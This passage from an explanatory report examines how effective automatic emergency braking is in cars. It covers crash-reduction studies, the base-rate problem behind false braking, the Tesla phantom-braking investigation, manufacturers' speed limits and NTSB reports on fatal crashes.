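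AEB helps some drivers and vehicles less than others. In the January 2025 study, the reduction was 52% for drivers under 25 but 35% for those aged 75 or over, figures that PARTS repeats in its 2026 report. The researchers did not establish why, but older drivers may have different kinds of crashes or respond differently to the warning.

AEB also seems to work better in lighter vehicles. It was about 4% more effective for each 1,000-pound (454 kg) decrease in a vehicle's maximum rated weight when fully loaded. Heavy-duty pickups showed no statistically significant reduction in crashes. The researchers excluded them from the weight calculation so that one unusual group would not determine the result. They could not fully separate the effect of weight from other differences between vehicle types.

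The records also show only whether a car left the factory with AEB, not whether the system was on. If 10% of drivers had switched it off, a 49% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 54% among those with the system on. The actual share of drivers who switch it off is unknown, and the next section examines why they do.

Unreported crashes can distort the result in either direction. If AEB prevents many minor collisions that nobody would have reported, police records understate its benefit. But AEB may also turn a serious collision into one so minor that nobody calls the police, which makes it look in the records as if the collision was prevented.

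Despite these differences, track tests help predict performance on the road. PARTS compared its crash results with tests from NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for buyers. In one test, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches another doing 20 mph and has to slow down by a set amount without help from the driver. Models that failed this test prevented a smaller share of real crashes than average.

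The comparison is weaker because some models had no test results in the data, and these models did better than average on the road. PARTS could not tell whether they had passed the test, failed it or never taken it, and advises caution about their results.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can reveal crashes that are never reported to the police. PARTS cites HLDI research that found some driver-assistance features reduce the frequency of bodily injury liability claims by up to 24%. These are claims against a driver for injuring someone else. The 24% is the largest reduction across a range of features, so it is not an estimate for AEB alone.

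A reduction of this size would be consistent with the crash records, although it is less than half the 55% reduction in rear-end injury crashes. Injury claims cover every kind of crash, including intersection crashes, which AEB rarely prevents. If rear-end crashes cause 36% of injuries, as in AAA's analysis, and AEB prevents 55% of those injuries, total injuries would fall by about 20%. The comparison is rough because AAA counted only certain crashes between two passenger vehicles, and insurers and police classify injuries differently.

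### Pedestrians

Pedestrian AEB has a much smaller measured effect. In the January 2025 study, vehicles with it had 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%. The category includes cyclists and people using scooters or wheelchairs, whom some systems may not be designed to detect. The later injury study found reductions of 8.5% overall and 10% for serious or fatal crashes, though the true reduction in serious or fatal crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 17.8%.

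These estimates depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. Using the raw counts, the same calculation as before gives a reduction of about 26%, which falls to 9% once the researchers account for other differences. If the adjustments are slightly wrong, the true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller.

A small effect is plausible because pedestrians return weaker radar echoes than cars and can step into the road with little warning. A difference is also harder to show because some of the vehicles without pedestrian AEB had AEB that responds to other vehicles.

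PARTS did not find that pedestrian AEB worked differently by day and by night. But the study included only about 4,200 pedestrian crashes involving vehicles with the system, which may be too few to detect even a substantial difference. AEB was less effective in the dark at preventing collisions with other vehicles, and a person in dark clothing is harder for a camera to detect than a vehicle. IIHS began evaluating pedestrian AEB in 2019 and later added night-time tests.

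## How rare must false braking be, and how often does it happen?

A car passes far more harmless objects than dangerous ones, so even a system that judges almost every object correctly can brake needlessly much more often than it brakes for a real danger. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a driver meets one emergency that calls for automatic braking every 200,000 km, and passes five harmless objects per kilometre that reflect radar strongly, such as signs and drain covers. The car then passes a million harmless reflectors for every emergency. If the system mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an obstacle, it brakes needlessly 100 times for each emergency. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would experience false braking seven or eight times a year, and a real emergency about once in thirteen years.

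The general formula is:

false brakings per justified braking = np/ed

Here n is the number of harmless reflectors per kilometre, p is the chance that the system brakes for each one, e is the number of emergencies per kilometre, and d is the share of emergencies in which the system brakes. False and justified braking are equally common when p = ed/n. If the system never misses an emergency, this means it brakes falsely for one in a million harmless reflectors. For nine out of ten brakings to be justified, it could brake falsely for only one in nine million.

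Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, described the same problem for systems that warn the driver. Collisions are so rare that even if a system detects most hazards and has a low false alarm rate, most of its warnings can be false.

Requiring two independent checks to agree would reduce false alarms to one in a million harmless objects if each check wrongly accepted one in 1,000. It would also miss more real obstacles. If each check recognises 95% of them, only about 90% pass both. The errors are also often not independent. A parked car on a bend returns a real echo and looks like a car on camera, so the system can wrongly treat it as a danger even when both sensors have identified it correctly.

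A field study of trucks gives a ratio close to the one in the example. *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, by Svenson, Grove and colleagues, covers the 150 American trucks whose stationary-object alerts were almost all false. The trucks recorded 8,604 of these alerts and did not brake for them. They braked 264 times for other objects, and about 90 of those brakings were in situations that required an immediate response. If the trucks had also braked at every stationary-object alert, there would have been roughly 90 false brakings for each braking that required an immediate response. The ratio is approximate because some trucks did not record every type of alert properly.

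Individual drivers' experiences can also differ widely from the average. A commuter may pass the same overhead sign 450 times a year. If the system wrongly brakes for that sign one time in 100, the commuter will have four or five false brakings a year there, however well the system handles other signs. The number of real emergencies varies too. One truck driver had 64 emergency brakings in 1,300 hours, and the video showed that none was false. No other driver with the same brand of system had more than nine.

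### What a false braking costs

The danger to the car behind depends on how much speed the braking car loses. If the driver behind brakes just as hard and for just as long, but starts later, the gap between the cars shrinks by:

gap used up = speed lost × reaction time

The table applies this to false braking at 8 m/s². It assumes the car behind follows one second back, which is close but common in heavy traffic, and that its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

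| Length of false braking | Speed lost from 30 km/h | Gap used up, of 8 m | Speed lost from 120 km/h | Gap used up, of 33 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 9 km/h | 4 m | 9 km/h | 4 m |
| 1 second | 29 km/h | 12 m | 29 km/h | 12 m |
| Until the car stops | 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 120 km/h | 50 m |

One second of false braking causes a collision at 30 km/h but not at 120 km/h, because the same following time gives a much longer gap at the higher speed. If the car brakes to a standstill, the driver behind hits it at either speed. The difference in speed at impact is about 29 km/h if the cars were travelling at 30 km/h, and 43 km/h if they were travelling at 120 km/h. A driver following two seconds behind would avoid all these collisions.

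But false braking is likely to last longer at high speed, because the system has to start braking further from the object. In the earlier example, a steel plate stays in the radar beam until the car is less than 6 m away. At 120 km/h, a system that brakes at the last point to brake starts 69 m from the plate, and the car has slowed to about 35 km/h by the time the radar loses the plate. At 30 km/h, the last point to brake is 4.3 m away, so the plate has left the beam before the system needs to brake.

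Braking later reduces how much a false alarm slows the car. If the system waits until the car is 25 m from the plate, the last point at which the driver could steer around it, the car slows from 120 km/h to about 102 km/h before the radar stops detecting the plate. But with the same delay, a car would hit a real obstacle at 96 km/h. These examples assume that the driver does not intervene and that the system releases the brakes as soon as the radar stops detecting the object.

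High-speed braking is even more dangerous when a heavy vehicle is following. A truck that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs about 23 m more than the car to stop from 90 km/h, plus the distance it travels while its driver reacts. From 30 km/h, it needs less than 3 m more to brake to a stop.

Low-speed false braking can also hurt people inside the vehicle. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Gong and Wang (2026) point out that sudden braking can injure standing bus passengers, citing earlier research that found injuries from falls and impacts during braking even at low speeds.

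### Weighing false braking against missed crashes

A designer who could put a number on each kind of harm could calculate when the car should brake. Let P be the probability of a collision, H the harm that braking would prevent if the danger is real, and C the harm that braking would cause if it is not. Braking is worthwhile when PH is greater than (1 − P)C, which gives a threshold of:

P = C/(C + H)

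If braking in a real emergency prevents 1,000 times as much harm as a false braking causes, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. Suppose, in the base-rate example, that one false braking in 1,000 leads to a collision. A system that brakes falsely 100 times for every collision it prevents would then cause only one collision for every ten it prevents.

Drivers would soon switch off such a system, even though most of the 100 false brakings would do no physical damage. The harm C must therefore include the later crashes that the system would have prevented if drivers had left it on.

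Real designs can differ greatly from the simple calculation. In 2016, Tesla planned to brake at full force on radar evidence only when the chance of a collision was about 99.99%. A plausible reason for such a high threshold is that designers do not fully trust the computer's probabilities, especially for rare situations missing from the test data. Probably nobody believes what the threshold implies if taken literally, that a false braking is about 10,000 times as harmful as failing to brake for a real obstacle.

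The benefit H is also smaller than the full harm of a collision, because an attentive driver may avoid the crash without help. The best threshold therefore varies with the driver and the moment.

Manufacturers may also set braking thresholds higher because they bear more responsibility for false braking than for a missed obstacle. A driver using an assistance system is still supposed to watch the road for obstacles it misses, but when the system brakes for nothing, it creates the danger.

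### Why drivers switch it off

Drivers can object to an intervention even when the sensors are right. Lees and Lee distinguish false collision warnings from unnecessary ones in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*. A false alarm occurs when there is no threat, and the driver cannot make sense of it. An unnecessary alarm occurs when the algorithm classifies a situation as dangerous but the driver disagrees, for example when the driver is behind a slow truck and about to change lanes.

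Intervening earlier produces more unnecessary alarms. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this as a fundamental trade-off in collision warning, because more time helps the driver avoid the hazard but also gives the hazard more time to disappear by itself. Frequent unnecessary alarms reduce trust, which makes the useful ones less effective.

In the truck study, drivers silenced a warning system that was rarely wrong. Half of the trucks had a camera that warned the driver when the truck left its lane, and a button that silenced the warnings for 15 minutes. About 1% to 2% of the warnings that Svenson and colleagues checked were false, but most of the rest came when drivers crossed the line on purpose. About 13% of the drivers pressed the button more than twice an hour, and some kept the warnings off almost permanently. Others pressed it so that the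 sound wouldn't wake a second driver sleeping in the cab.

Emergency braking intervenes far less often than forward collision warning sounds, and drivers seem to tolerate it better. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018), in *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, followed 1,021 Cadillacs from model year 2015 for about a year. Drivers had full automatic braking on for 96.4% of driving time, warnings with only very limited braking for 1.9%, and everything off for 1.7%. Only 17 of the cars made most of their trips with the system off. In the researchers' earlier study of forward collision warning, drivers left the warning on 91% of the time.

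These figures may be higher than for drivers in general. Full braking was the factory setting, and 94% of the cars showed no change of setting during the study. The main drivers were 58 years old on average, and all the owners had agreed to share their data. The results would probably be different for a car that braked falsely every month.

Drivers who switch the system off can easily cancel the benefit of making it more sensitive. Suppose a carmaker lowers the braking threshold so that the system prevents 55% of rear-end crashes instead of 50%. If one driver in eleven then switches it off because of the extra false alarms, the overall reduction falls back to 50%.

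### How often cars and trucks brake falsely

The Cadillac study gives the best distance-based count of how often emergency braking activates in ordinary cars. Over 11.9 million miles (19.1 million km), the cars recorded 1,237 AEB activations, or about one every 9,600 miles (15,500 km). This count includes activations that only added to the driver's own braking. 44% of the cars had none.

Most of these activations were too brief, or happened at too low a speed, to matter much. More than half happened at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, and another 199 lasted no more than 0.08 seconds. The remaining 370 amounted to one every 32,000 miles (52,000 km). In two-thirds of them, the system braked automatically without the extra force it adds when a driver brakes in a panic, and the car slowed by less than 1 mph on average.

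Flannagan and colleagues had no video, so they could not count false activations directly. Instead they looked for places where the system had braked more than once, since a misleading bridge or sign should trigger it repeatedly. They found 55 such places, but at each one all the activations came from a single car. At 49 of them the average speed was below 10 mph, and nearly all of those were driveways or car parks. One of the other six was on a freeway, and street-level images showed no obvious cause at any of the six.

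This method would miss a sign that triggered the system only once. With about a thousand cars spread over 46 states, two of them would seldom pass the same sign. The method is therefore better at showing that there are no places that cause many false activations than at estimating the total number of false activations.

The researchers also examined the 20 activations with the largest speed losses, which ranged from 9.5 to 35.6 mph. They judged one potentially unwanted. If it was false, the cars had one false braking of this severity in 19 million km. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as one in about 3.4 million km. The sample also includes the drivers' own braking. General Motors, which made the cars, took part in the research.

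The number is low partly because the system seldom braked hard. At higher speeds it usually braked only lightly, and full automatic braking at those speeds occurred in 0.5% of all activations. Braking lightly makes severe false braking rarer, but it also limits how much the system can do in a real emergency.

The truck study did have video. Svenson and colleagues reviewed all 264 emergency brakings and judged nine to be false, or 3.4%. The two brands of system differed greatly:

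| | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving | 38,605 | 11,758 |
| Emergency brakings | 234 | 30 |
| False | 1 | 8 |
| Share that came before the driver needed to react | 68% | 13% |
| Share in response to an immediate conflict | 31% | 60% |

Brand B braked falsely about once in 1,500 hours, or about once in 70,000 km at the trucks' average speed of roughly 30 mph. Brand A did so once in the whole study, equivalent to nearly 2 million km. But Brand A braked about 160 times for real vehicles before the situation required an immediate response. Drivers may find such braking as annoying as a false alarm, so counting only false braking may make Brand A look better than it seemed to its drivers.

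The false brakings were mild. Brand B's eight lasted 0.29 seconds on average and slowed the truck by 2.9 mph, compared with 1.87 seconds and 11 mph when the system responded to an immediate conflict. These averages exclude any braking by the driver after the system released the brakes. In Brand A's single case, the driver kept pressing the accelerator and the truck did not slow down.

Because both brands ignored stationary objects when braking, these rates do not apply to newer systems that brake for stopped vehicles.

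### False braking decisions on London buses

In their 2026 thesis, Gong and Wang examined recordings from 20 Volvo buses on regular routes in London between December 2023 and May 2026. The software ran in "shadow mode", recording when it would have braked without controlling the bus, so its false decisions to brake did not affect passengers.

The researchers searched 3,151 readable recordings, each typically covering a driver's shift or part of one. They selected events in which the system was in an active braking state, the bus was travelling faster than 10 km/h, and the deceleration was at least 1.5 m/s². They found 123 such events, with an average speed of 23 km/h.

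They classified an event as false if it met either of two conditions. The first was a time to collision longer than both 1.4 seconds and v/2a, with a set to 3 m/s². A bus that brakes fairly gently must start braking by v/2a seconds before the collision to avoid it, so a longer time means the system could have waited. The second was that the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the system's decision.

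By this definition, 63 of the 123 events (51%) were false. Of these, 21 met only the first condition, 21 only the second, and 21 both. One bus had 27 of the 63 false events, while six buses had no events of any kind. Gong and Wang suggest that sensor alignment, software or the bus's route could explain the difference.

The second condition is a poor test of whether braking was needed, because it is also met when a distracted driver fails to brake for a real obstacle, which is the situation emergency braking is meant for. If braking were justified in all 21 events that met only this condition, the share of false decisions would fall to 34%.

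The classification can also undercount false events. In 60 events the radar had no identifiable target ahead, so the researchers could not calculate a time to collision. They counted 43 of these as justified, essentially because the driver was braking, but drivers also brake for bus stops and traffic lights. If all 43 were false, the false share would rise to 86%.

Some evidence supports the labels. The driver pressed the accelerator soon after 23 of the 63 decisions classified as false, but after only one of the 60 classified as justified. A driver who accelerates probably sees no danger. But this evidence is not fully independent of the labels, because one condition for classifying an event as false was that the driver was not braking, and a driver who is accelerating meets that condition.

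The thesis gives no distance, so a rate per kilometre cannot be calculated from it. There was about one apparently false decision for every 50 recordings. Only one of the 123 events had video, and it confirmed a real threat. The study shows that false decisions also happen off motorways, since more than half of the events took place at 20 to 35 km/h, in traffic where people and vehicles often come close without colliding.

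### The Tesla investigation

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in 2021–2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened the case, estimated that it covered 416,000 cars and counted 354 complaints from the previous nine months. Owners said that their cars braked suddenly at highway speed with adaptive cruise control on, sometimes several times in one trip.

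The number of complaints grew quickly. NHTSA (2022) reported 758 in a letter to Tesla on 4 May. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 by the end of the investigation. By then, the investigation had grown to cover about 695,000 cars.

NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 and announced it on 2 July. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which explains the decision, gives a total of 25,900 reports after duplicates were removed, most of them from Tesla's own records. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², which is clearly noticeable but less than half of full braking. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

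The agency identified no collisions and, in its final count, no injuries, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) had mentioned at least one complaint that reported an injury. It concluded that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision, and that the demonstrated hazard was low. Closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and NHTSA can still take further action.

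Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) compares these with 300 when the investigation opened, but the 300 is a running total, while the later figures each cover a year or less. The closing document gives totals of 99 at the end of 2021 and 314 when the case opened, so about 215 complaints arrived in less than seven weeks. The rate of complaints therefore fell even more steeply than the comparison suggests.

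NHTSA found that the problem was "separate and distinct" from AEB, although early press coverage had described it as a fault in emergency braking. The problem happened only while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driving features was on. Emergency braking is active whether or not the driver uses these features, and it comes with audible and visible warnings. The 25,900 reports therefore cannot be used to calculate a false-braking rate for Tesla's AEB.

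They are still relevant to whether cameras would solve the problem of false detections. Tesla removed the forward radar from both models in 2021, The Drive reported, and relied on cameras instead. NHTSA found that some of the behavior in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with this mid-year change. The investigation therefore covered cars built with and without radar, but the agency did not publish how many there were of each, so nobody can use the case to compare the two designs.

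The complaints nevertheless suggest that cameras can cause false braking too. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. A shadow does not reflect radar but can look like an object to a camera. This explanation fits the timing, though the new software could also have been less mature than the old, regardless of its sensors. Removing radar eliminates false echoes from bridges and drain covers, but it also removes a distance measurement that could show that a dark patch is flat.

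### Why complaints are a poor measure

Complaint counts depend heavily on publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Tesla owners sent NHTSA hundreds of complaints in February 2022 after a Washington Post article on the subject. Another 404 arrived in the eleven weeks after the investigation opened, more than in the nine months before it. The cars probably did not become so much worse, especially since Tesla was releasing updates to fix the problem. NHTSA noted that complaints rose and fell with public events such as a recall and media coverage.

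Many drivers never contact the regulator. Tesla had recorded 25,731 incidents, about 22 times as many as owners had reported to NHTSA, and even Tesla's records depend partly on who chose to complain. A single complaint may also describe a car that brakes falsely several times a day. The number of complaints can therefore be much lower than the number of false brakings, by an unknown factor that changes over time.

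Drivers also cannot always tell which system braked or why. As the Tesla case shows, they can easily confuse cruise control with emergency braking. They may report a false alarm when the car braked for a real hazard they had not noticed. Complaints can reveal a fault worth investigating, but calculating a false-alarm rate requires a record of every activation, the distance driven and a way to check what was ahead. The truck study had all of these for only 264 brakings, while the Cadillac study covered at least four times the distance but had no video.

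## Is emergency braking really switched off at higher speeds?

Some systems stop working above a set speed, but in many cars emergency braking still responds to moving vehicles at 200 km/h or more. These cars often don't brake for stationary vehicles or pedestrians at those speeds. Carmakers also limit the function in less obvious ways, for example by warning the driver without braking, or by braking less.

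### A hard upper limit

Volvo's first City Safety system did not work above 30 km/h. But buyers of the XC60 could add a separate system, Collision Warning with Auto Brake, and Volvo Cars advertised the combination as braking automatically "at all speeds".

Some much newer cars also have hard limits. The 2022 Kia Soul's emergency braking works from 8 km/h to just under 65 km/h (40 mph), whether the obstacle is a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian, according to the manual pages in ManualsLib's *Driving your vehicle*.

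Some hard limits are temporary. The cars Tesla began building with new hardware in October 2016 had no emergency braking at first. When Tesla added it in spring 2017, it worked only up to 28 mph (45 km/h), compared with 90 mph (145 km/h) on older cars, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla Reintroduces Automatic Emergency Braking (Hardware 2.0 Vehicles)* (2017) reports. Tesla planned to raise the limit in stages. It could do this by updating software, without better brakes, so it was probably waiting until it trusted the new system. In 2023 it raised the upper limit in its manual from 90 to 124 mph (200 km/h), according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Automatic Emergency Braking now works in reverse and at higher speeds* (2023).

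### No braking for stationary vehicles

In the 2021 Mercedes-Benz S-Class, automatic emergency braking works up to about 250 km/h for moving vehicles ahead, but only up to 100 km/h for stationary ones. At 130 km/h on a motorway, the system can brake for a slow truck but not for a broken-down one.

The limit for stationary vehicles has risen. Mercedes-Benz's *2008 s550 4matic* gives about 70 km/h for a radar-based system that strengthened the driver's braking. By 2016 it was 80 km/h in Mercedes-Benz cars with automatic braking. The limit also varies within a single model. The 2020 manual for a compact Mercedes-Benz lists 50, 80 and 100 km/h, apparently depending on the car's equipment and on whether the system is warning, braking by itself or helping the driver brake.

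### A warning without braking

BMW's *System limits of the camera-based driver assistance system* (2016) describes a low-cost system that used a camera and no radar. Above 60 km/h, it warned the driver and raised the pressure in the brakes so the brakes would respond faster, but it did not brake on its own.

Below 60 km/h the system braked by itself, but only at 4 m/s² and for at most 1.5 seconds. That slows the car by about 22 km/h, so a car travelling at just under 60 km/h would still hit a stationary vehicle at about 38 km/h if the driver did nothing.

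The 2025 Ioniq 5, for example, warns of a pedestrian ahead at up to 85 km/h but brakes for one only up to 65 km/h, according to Hyundai's *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist Operation*. Between 65 and 75 km/h, it may steer to avoid the person if there is enough room in the lane.

### Weaker or shorter braking

The Ioniq 5 also brakes less forcefully at high speed. It can brake weakly at up to 200 km/h, but it brakes strongly only up to 130 km/h for a moving vehicle and 85 km/h for a stopped one. On some cars the limit for stopped vehicles rises to 100 km/h, apparently when the system calculates that a lane change would be unlikely to prevent the collision. In that case it also brakes earlier.

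Other carmakers have limited how long the car brakes. According to an older Model 3 manual, Tesla's system released the brakes at 56 km/h or faster once it had slowed the car by 50 km/h. From 90 km/h, for example, it would slow the car to 40 km/h and then stop braking. The fuller of BMW's systems for the X5 could automatically brake the car to a standstill, but above about 210 km/h it gave only a brief pulse of the brakes (BMW, 2016).

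A cap on the speed reduction makes false braking much less dangerous. In the earlier example of a car following one second behind at 120 km/h, false braking to a standstill led to a collision. If the car ahead loses only 50 km/h, the second car uses up 21 m of its 33 m gap, so the cars do not collide. However, a car approaching a real stationary obstacle at 120 km/h would still hit it at 70 km/h, with about a third of its original kinetic energy.

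### Full function at motorway speed

The *Collision Avoidance Assist* section of Tesla's current Model S manual lists an operating range of 5 to 200 km/h for emergency braking. It lists no cap on the speed reduction and no lower maximum operating speed for stationary vehicles. Tesla warns that the system may brake inappropriately or not at all, for instance when debris is on the road or a vehicle is only partly in the car's path.

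The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E's emergency braking is specified to work over an even wider range of speeds, up to the car's top speed for moving and stationary vehicles and up to 50 mph (80 km/h) for pedestrians and cyclists. These limits appear in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates serious transport accidents.

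The table compares the highest speeds at which these systems brake automatically. For the Hyundai it shows the limits for strong braking.

| Car | Moving vehicle | Stationary vehicle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW with camera only, 2016 | 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class, 2021 | 250 km/h | 100 km/h | 70 km/h standing, 120 km/h crossing |
| Kia Soul, 2022 | 65 km/h | 65 km/h | 65 km/h |
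| Ford Mustang Mach-E, 2022 | top speed | top speed | 80 km/h |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5, 2025 | 130 km/h | 85 or 100 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Tesla Model S, current | 200 km/h | 200 km/h | 200 km/h |

The limits can also differ between markets. Hyundai's *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist operation*, a 2024 manual for Australia, gives a limit of 75 km/h for strong braking behind a stopped vehicle.

These figures are the speeds at which a system may brake, not the speeds from which it can stop the car. Hyundai tells owners that the speed range may shrink depending on traffic and surroundings. A car with a high limit can also fail to brake at speeds far below it.

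### Two fatal crashes in Ford cars

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering but requires the driver to watch the road. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly to avoid a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver.

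Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Hyundai in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The impact pushed the Hyundai into a stationary Toyota, and the drivers of both those cars died. As in the earlier crash, a car ahead of the Mach-E had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments before.

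The investigators found no record that the driver or the car braked or steered before either impact. Each Ford had two functions that could have slowed it, and they failed to do so for different reasons.

Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph (105 km/h), meaning those its sensors have never detected as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because the system might mistake signs, overpasses or bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and sudden braking could endanger surrounding traffic. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

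Emergency braking had no such limit, but it required a high level of confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that level, given the high speed, the darkness, the movements of nearby vehicles and the fact that the vehicle ahead was stationary. Ford had an interest in presenting the failure as a limit of the whole industry's technology, but the NTSB also concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle.

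At 120 km/h, a car must start braking at least about 70 m from an obstacle to avoid hitting it. Cruise control normally brakes more gently, so it has to identify the obstacle from much further away. Stopping from 65 mph (105 km/h) at a deceleration of 3 m/s² takes about 140 m. Ford argued that the greater distance makes the system more likely to select the wrong object.

The Board named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both crashes. In San Antonio the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and relied too much on the automation. The car also could not detect and respond to the Honda, which contributed to the crash. The Honda's position in the lane was another factor. Its driver was drunk and may have stopped there for that reason. In Philadelphia the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone.

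Speed also contributed to the Philadelphia crash. The investigators concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to reduce the severity of the crash. Its stopping distance would have been less than 40% of that at its actual speed, and the cruise control's restriction on stationary vehicles would not have applied.

Drivers can also turn emergency braking off in the Mach-E and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB recommended that Ford prevent this in new vehicles.

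The new American standard covers situations like these. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, justified the proposal to delay it to 2031 by saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

### A fire truck in Culver City

An earlier crash shows that a car can fail to brake for a stationary vehicle even at a speed where stopping would be easy. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes how a 2014 Tesla Model S hit a fire truck in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018, without injuring anyone. The truck was parked diagonally across a carpool lane on Interstate 405 with its emergency lights flashing.

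The Tesla was following a large vehicle at about 21 mph (34 km/h), with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. Three to four seconds before the crash, the large vehicle changed lanes to go around the fire truck. Autopilot no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set.

The system detected a stationary object only 0.49 seconds before impact and warned the driver. Emergency braking never activated, and the Tesla hit the truck at 50 km/h (31 mph). Even if the brakes had reached full force at the moment of detection, the car would still have hit it at roughly 30 km/h (19 mph).

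But when the vehicle ahead changed lanes, the Tesla was still about 35 to 45 m from the truck. At 21 mph it needed less than 6 m to stop. Its speed was also within the emergency braking system's range, so neither the brakes nor a speed limit in the software can explain why it did not stop.

Tesla told the investigators that the radar and camera both had to identify a threat before the car would brake, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent identification. A fire truck parked at an angle may well have had such a shape. The NTSB could not check what the camera had recorded because the data were not available. It also noted that a stationary vehicle is especially hard to respond to when the vehicle in front suddenly moves out of the way, because the system then has little time to assess it. Several car models had performed poorly when Euro NCAP tested similar situations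 in 2018.

The driver could have prevented the crash. He told investigators that he never saw the truck, and the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was his failure to respond to the truck, because he was inattentive and relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which allowed him to stop paying attention, and his use of the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

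### A dispute between Chinese carmakers

In autumn 2023, two Chinese executives argued publicly about the speeds at which a car should brake by itself. Zhou (2023) reports in *Huawei director scorns Xpeng AEB tech* that He Xiaopeng, chairman of the carmaker XPeng, criticised an unnamed competitor's system for too much false braking. He considered emergency braking suitable only up to 60 km/h, because false braking at higher speeds could terrify passengers.

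Richard Yu, who ran Huawei's car business, had promoted a higher limit. At the launch of the AITO M7 in September, he said that emergency braking was safe at up to 90 km/h and could reduce accidents by 90%. He responded to the criticism by mocking "certain automotive industry leaders" who, in his view, did not understand the technology.

According to Pandaily's *Huawei AITO's AEB Failure*, He Xiaopeng wrote on 9 November that he and Yu had discussed the technical direction, but they reached no conclusion. Neither report gives a false-braking rate for either company's cars, so we can't tell from the dispute whose limit was safer.

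Both positions had some basis. In the simple model, a system must brake about 0.8 seconds before the driver runs out of time to swerve to prevent a collision from 90 km/h, compared with about 0.3 seconds from 60 km/h. But a system that stops working at 60 km/h gives no help in the faster crashes that cause most deaths.

newmobility.news' *Autonomous braking at 130 km/h* (2025) reports that in June 2025, less than two years after the dispute, XPeng showed its G7 braking automatically from 130 km/h, far beyond its chairman's limit. Stopping from that speed at a deceleration of 8 m/s² takes about 82 m. The demonstration suggests that the car can recognise an obstacle early enough to brake from high speed, but one test cannot show how often it would brake unnecessarily.

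### Where the limits come from

The strongest evidence that some of the limits exist because of false braking is Ford's explanation of its 65 mph restriction. That restriction applies to cruise control, but the same concern affects emergency braking. Volvo Cars told V70 owners that City Safety acts as late as possible "in order to avoid unnecessary intervention".

The differences between obstacles also suggest that recognition is a large part of the problem. At 250 km/h, the Mercedes S-Class may brake for a car doing 100 km/h, which it is approaching at 150 km/h, but it does not brake for a stationary car at 110 km/h. Stopping distance cannot explain this. Clutter can, because almost all harmless reflectors are stationary, which makes a stationary car harder to tell apart from them. The limits for pedestrians follow a similar pattern, with 120 km/h for a person crossing the road and 70 km/h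 for one standing still.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem at high speed because the car takes longer to stop, so the system has to brake while the driver could still swerve. Hyundai's system works up to a higher speed when a lane change would not help, which fits this explanation. For pedestrians, the system must also predict whether they will stop. At 65 km/h it has to brake 1.1 seconds before impact. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 1.6 m in that time and may still stop before entering the car's path.

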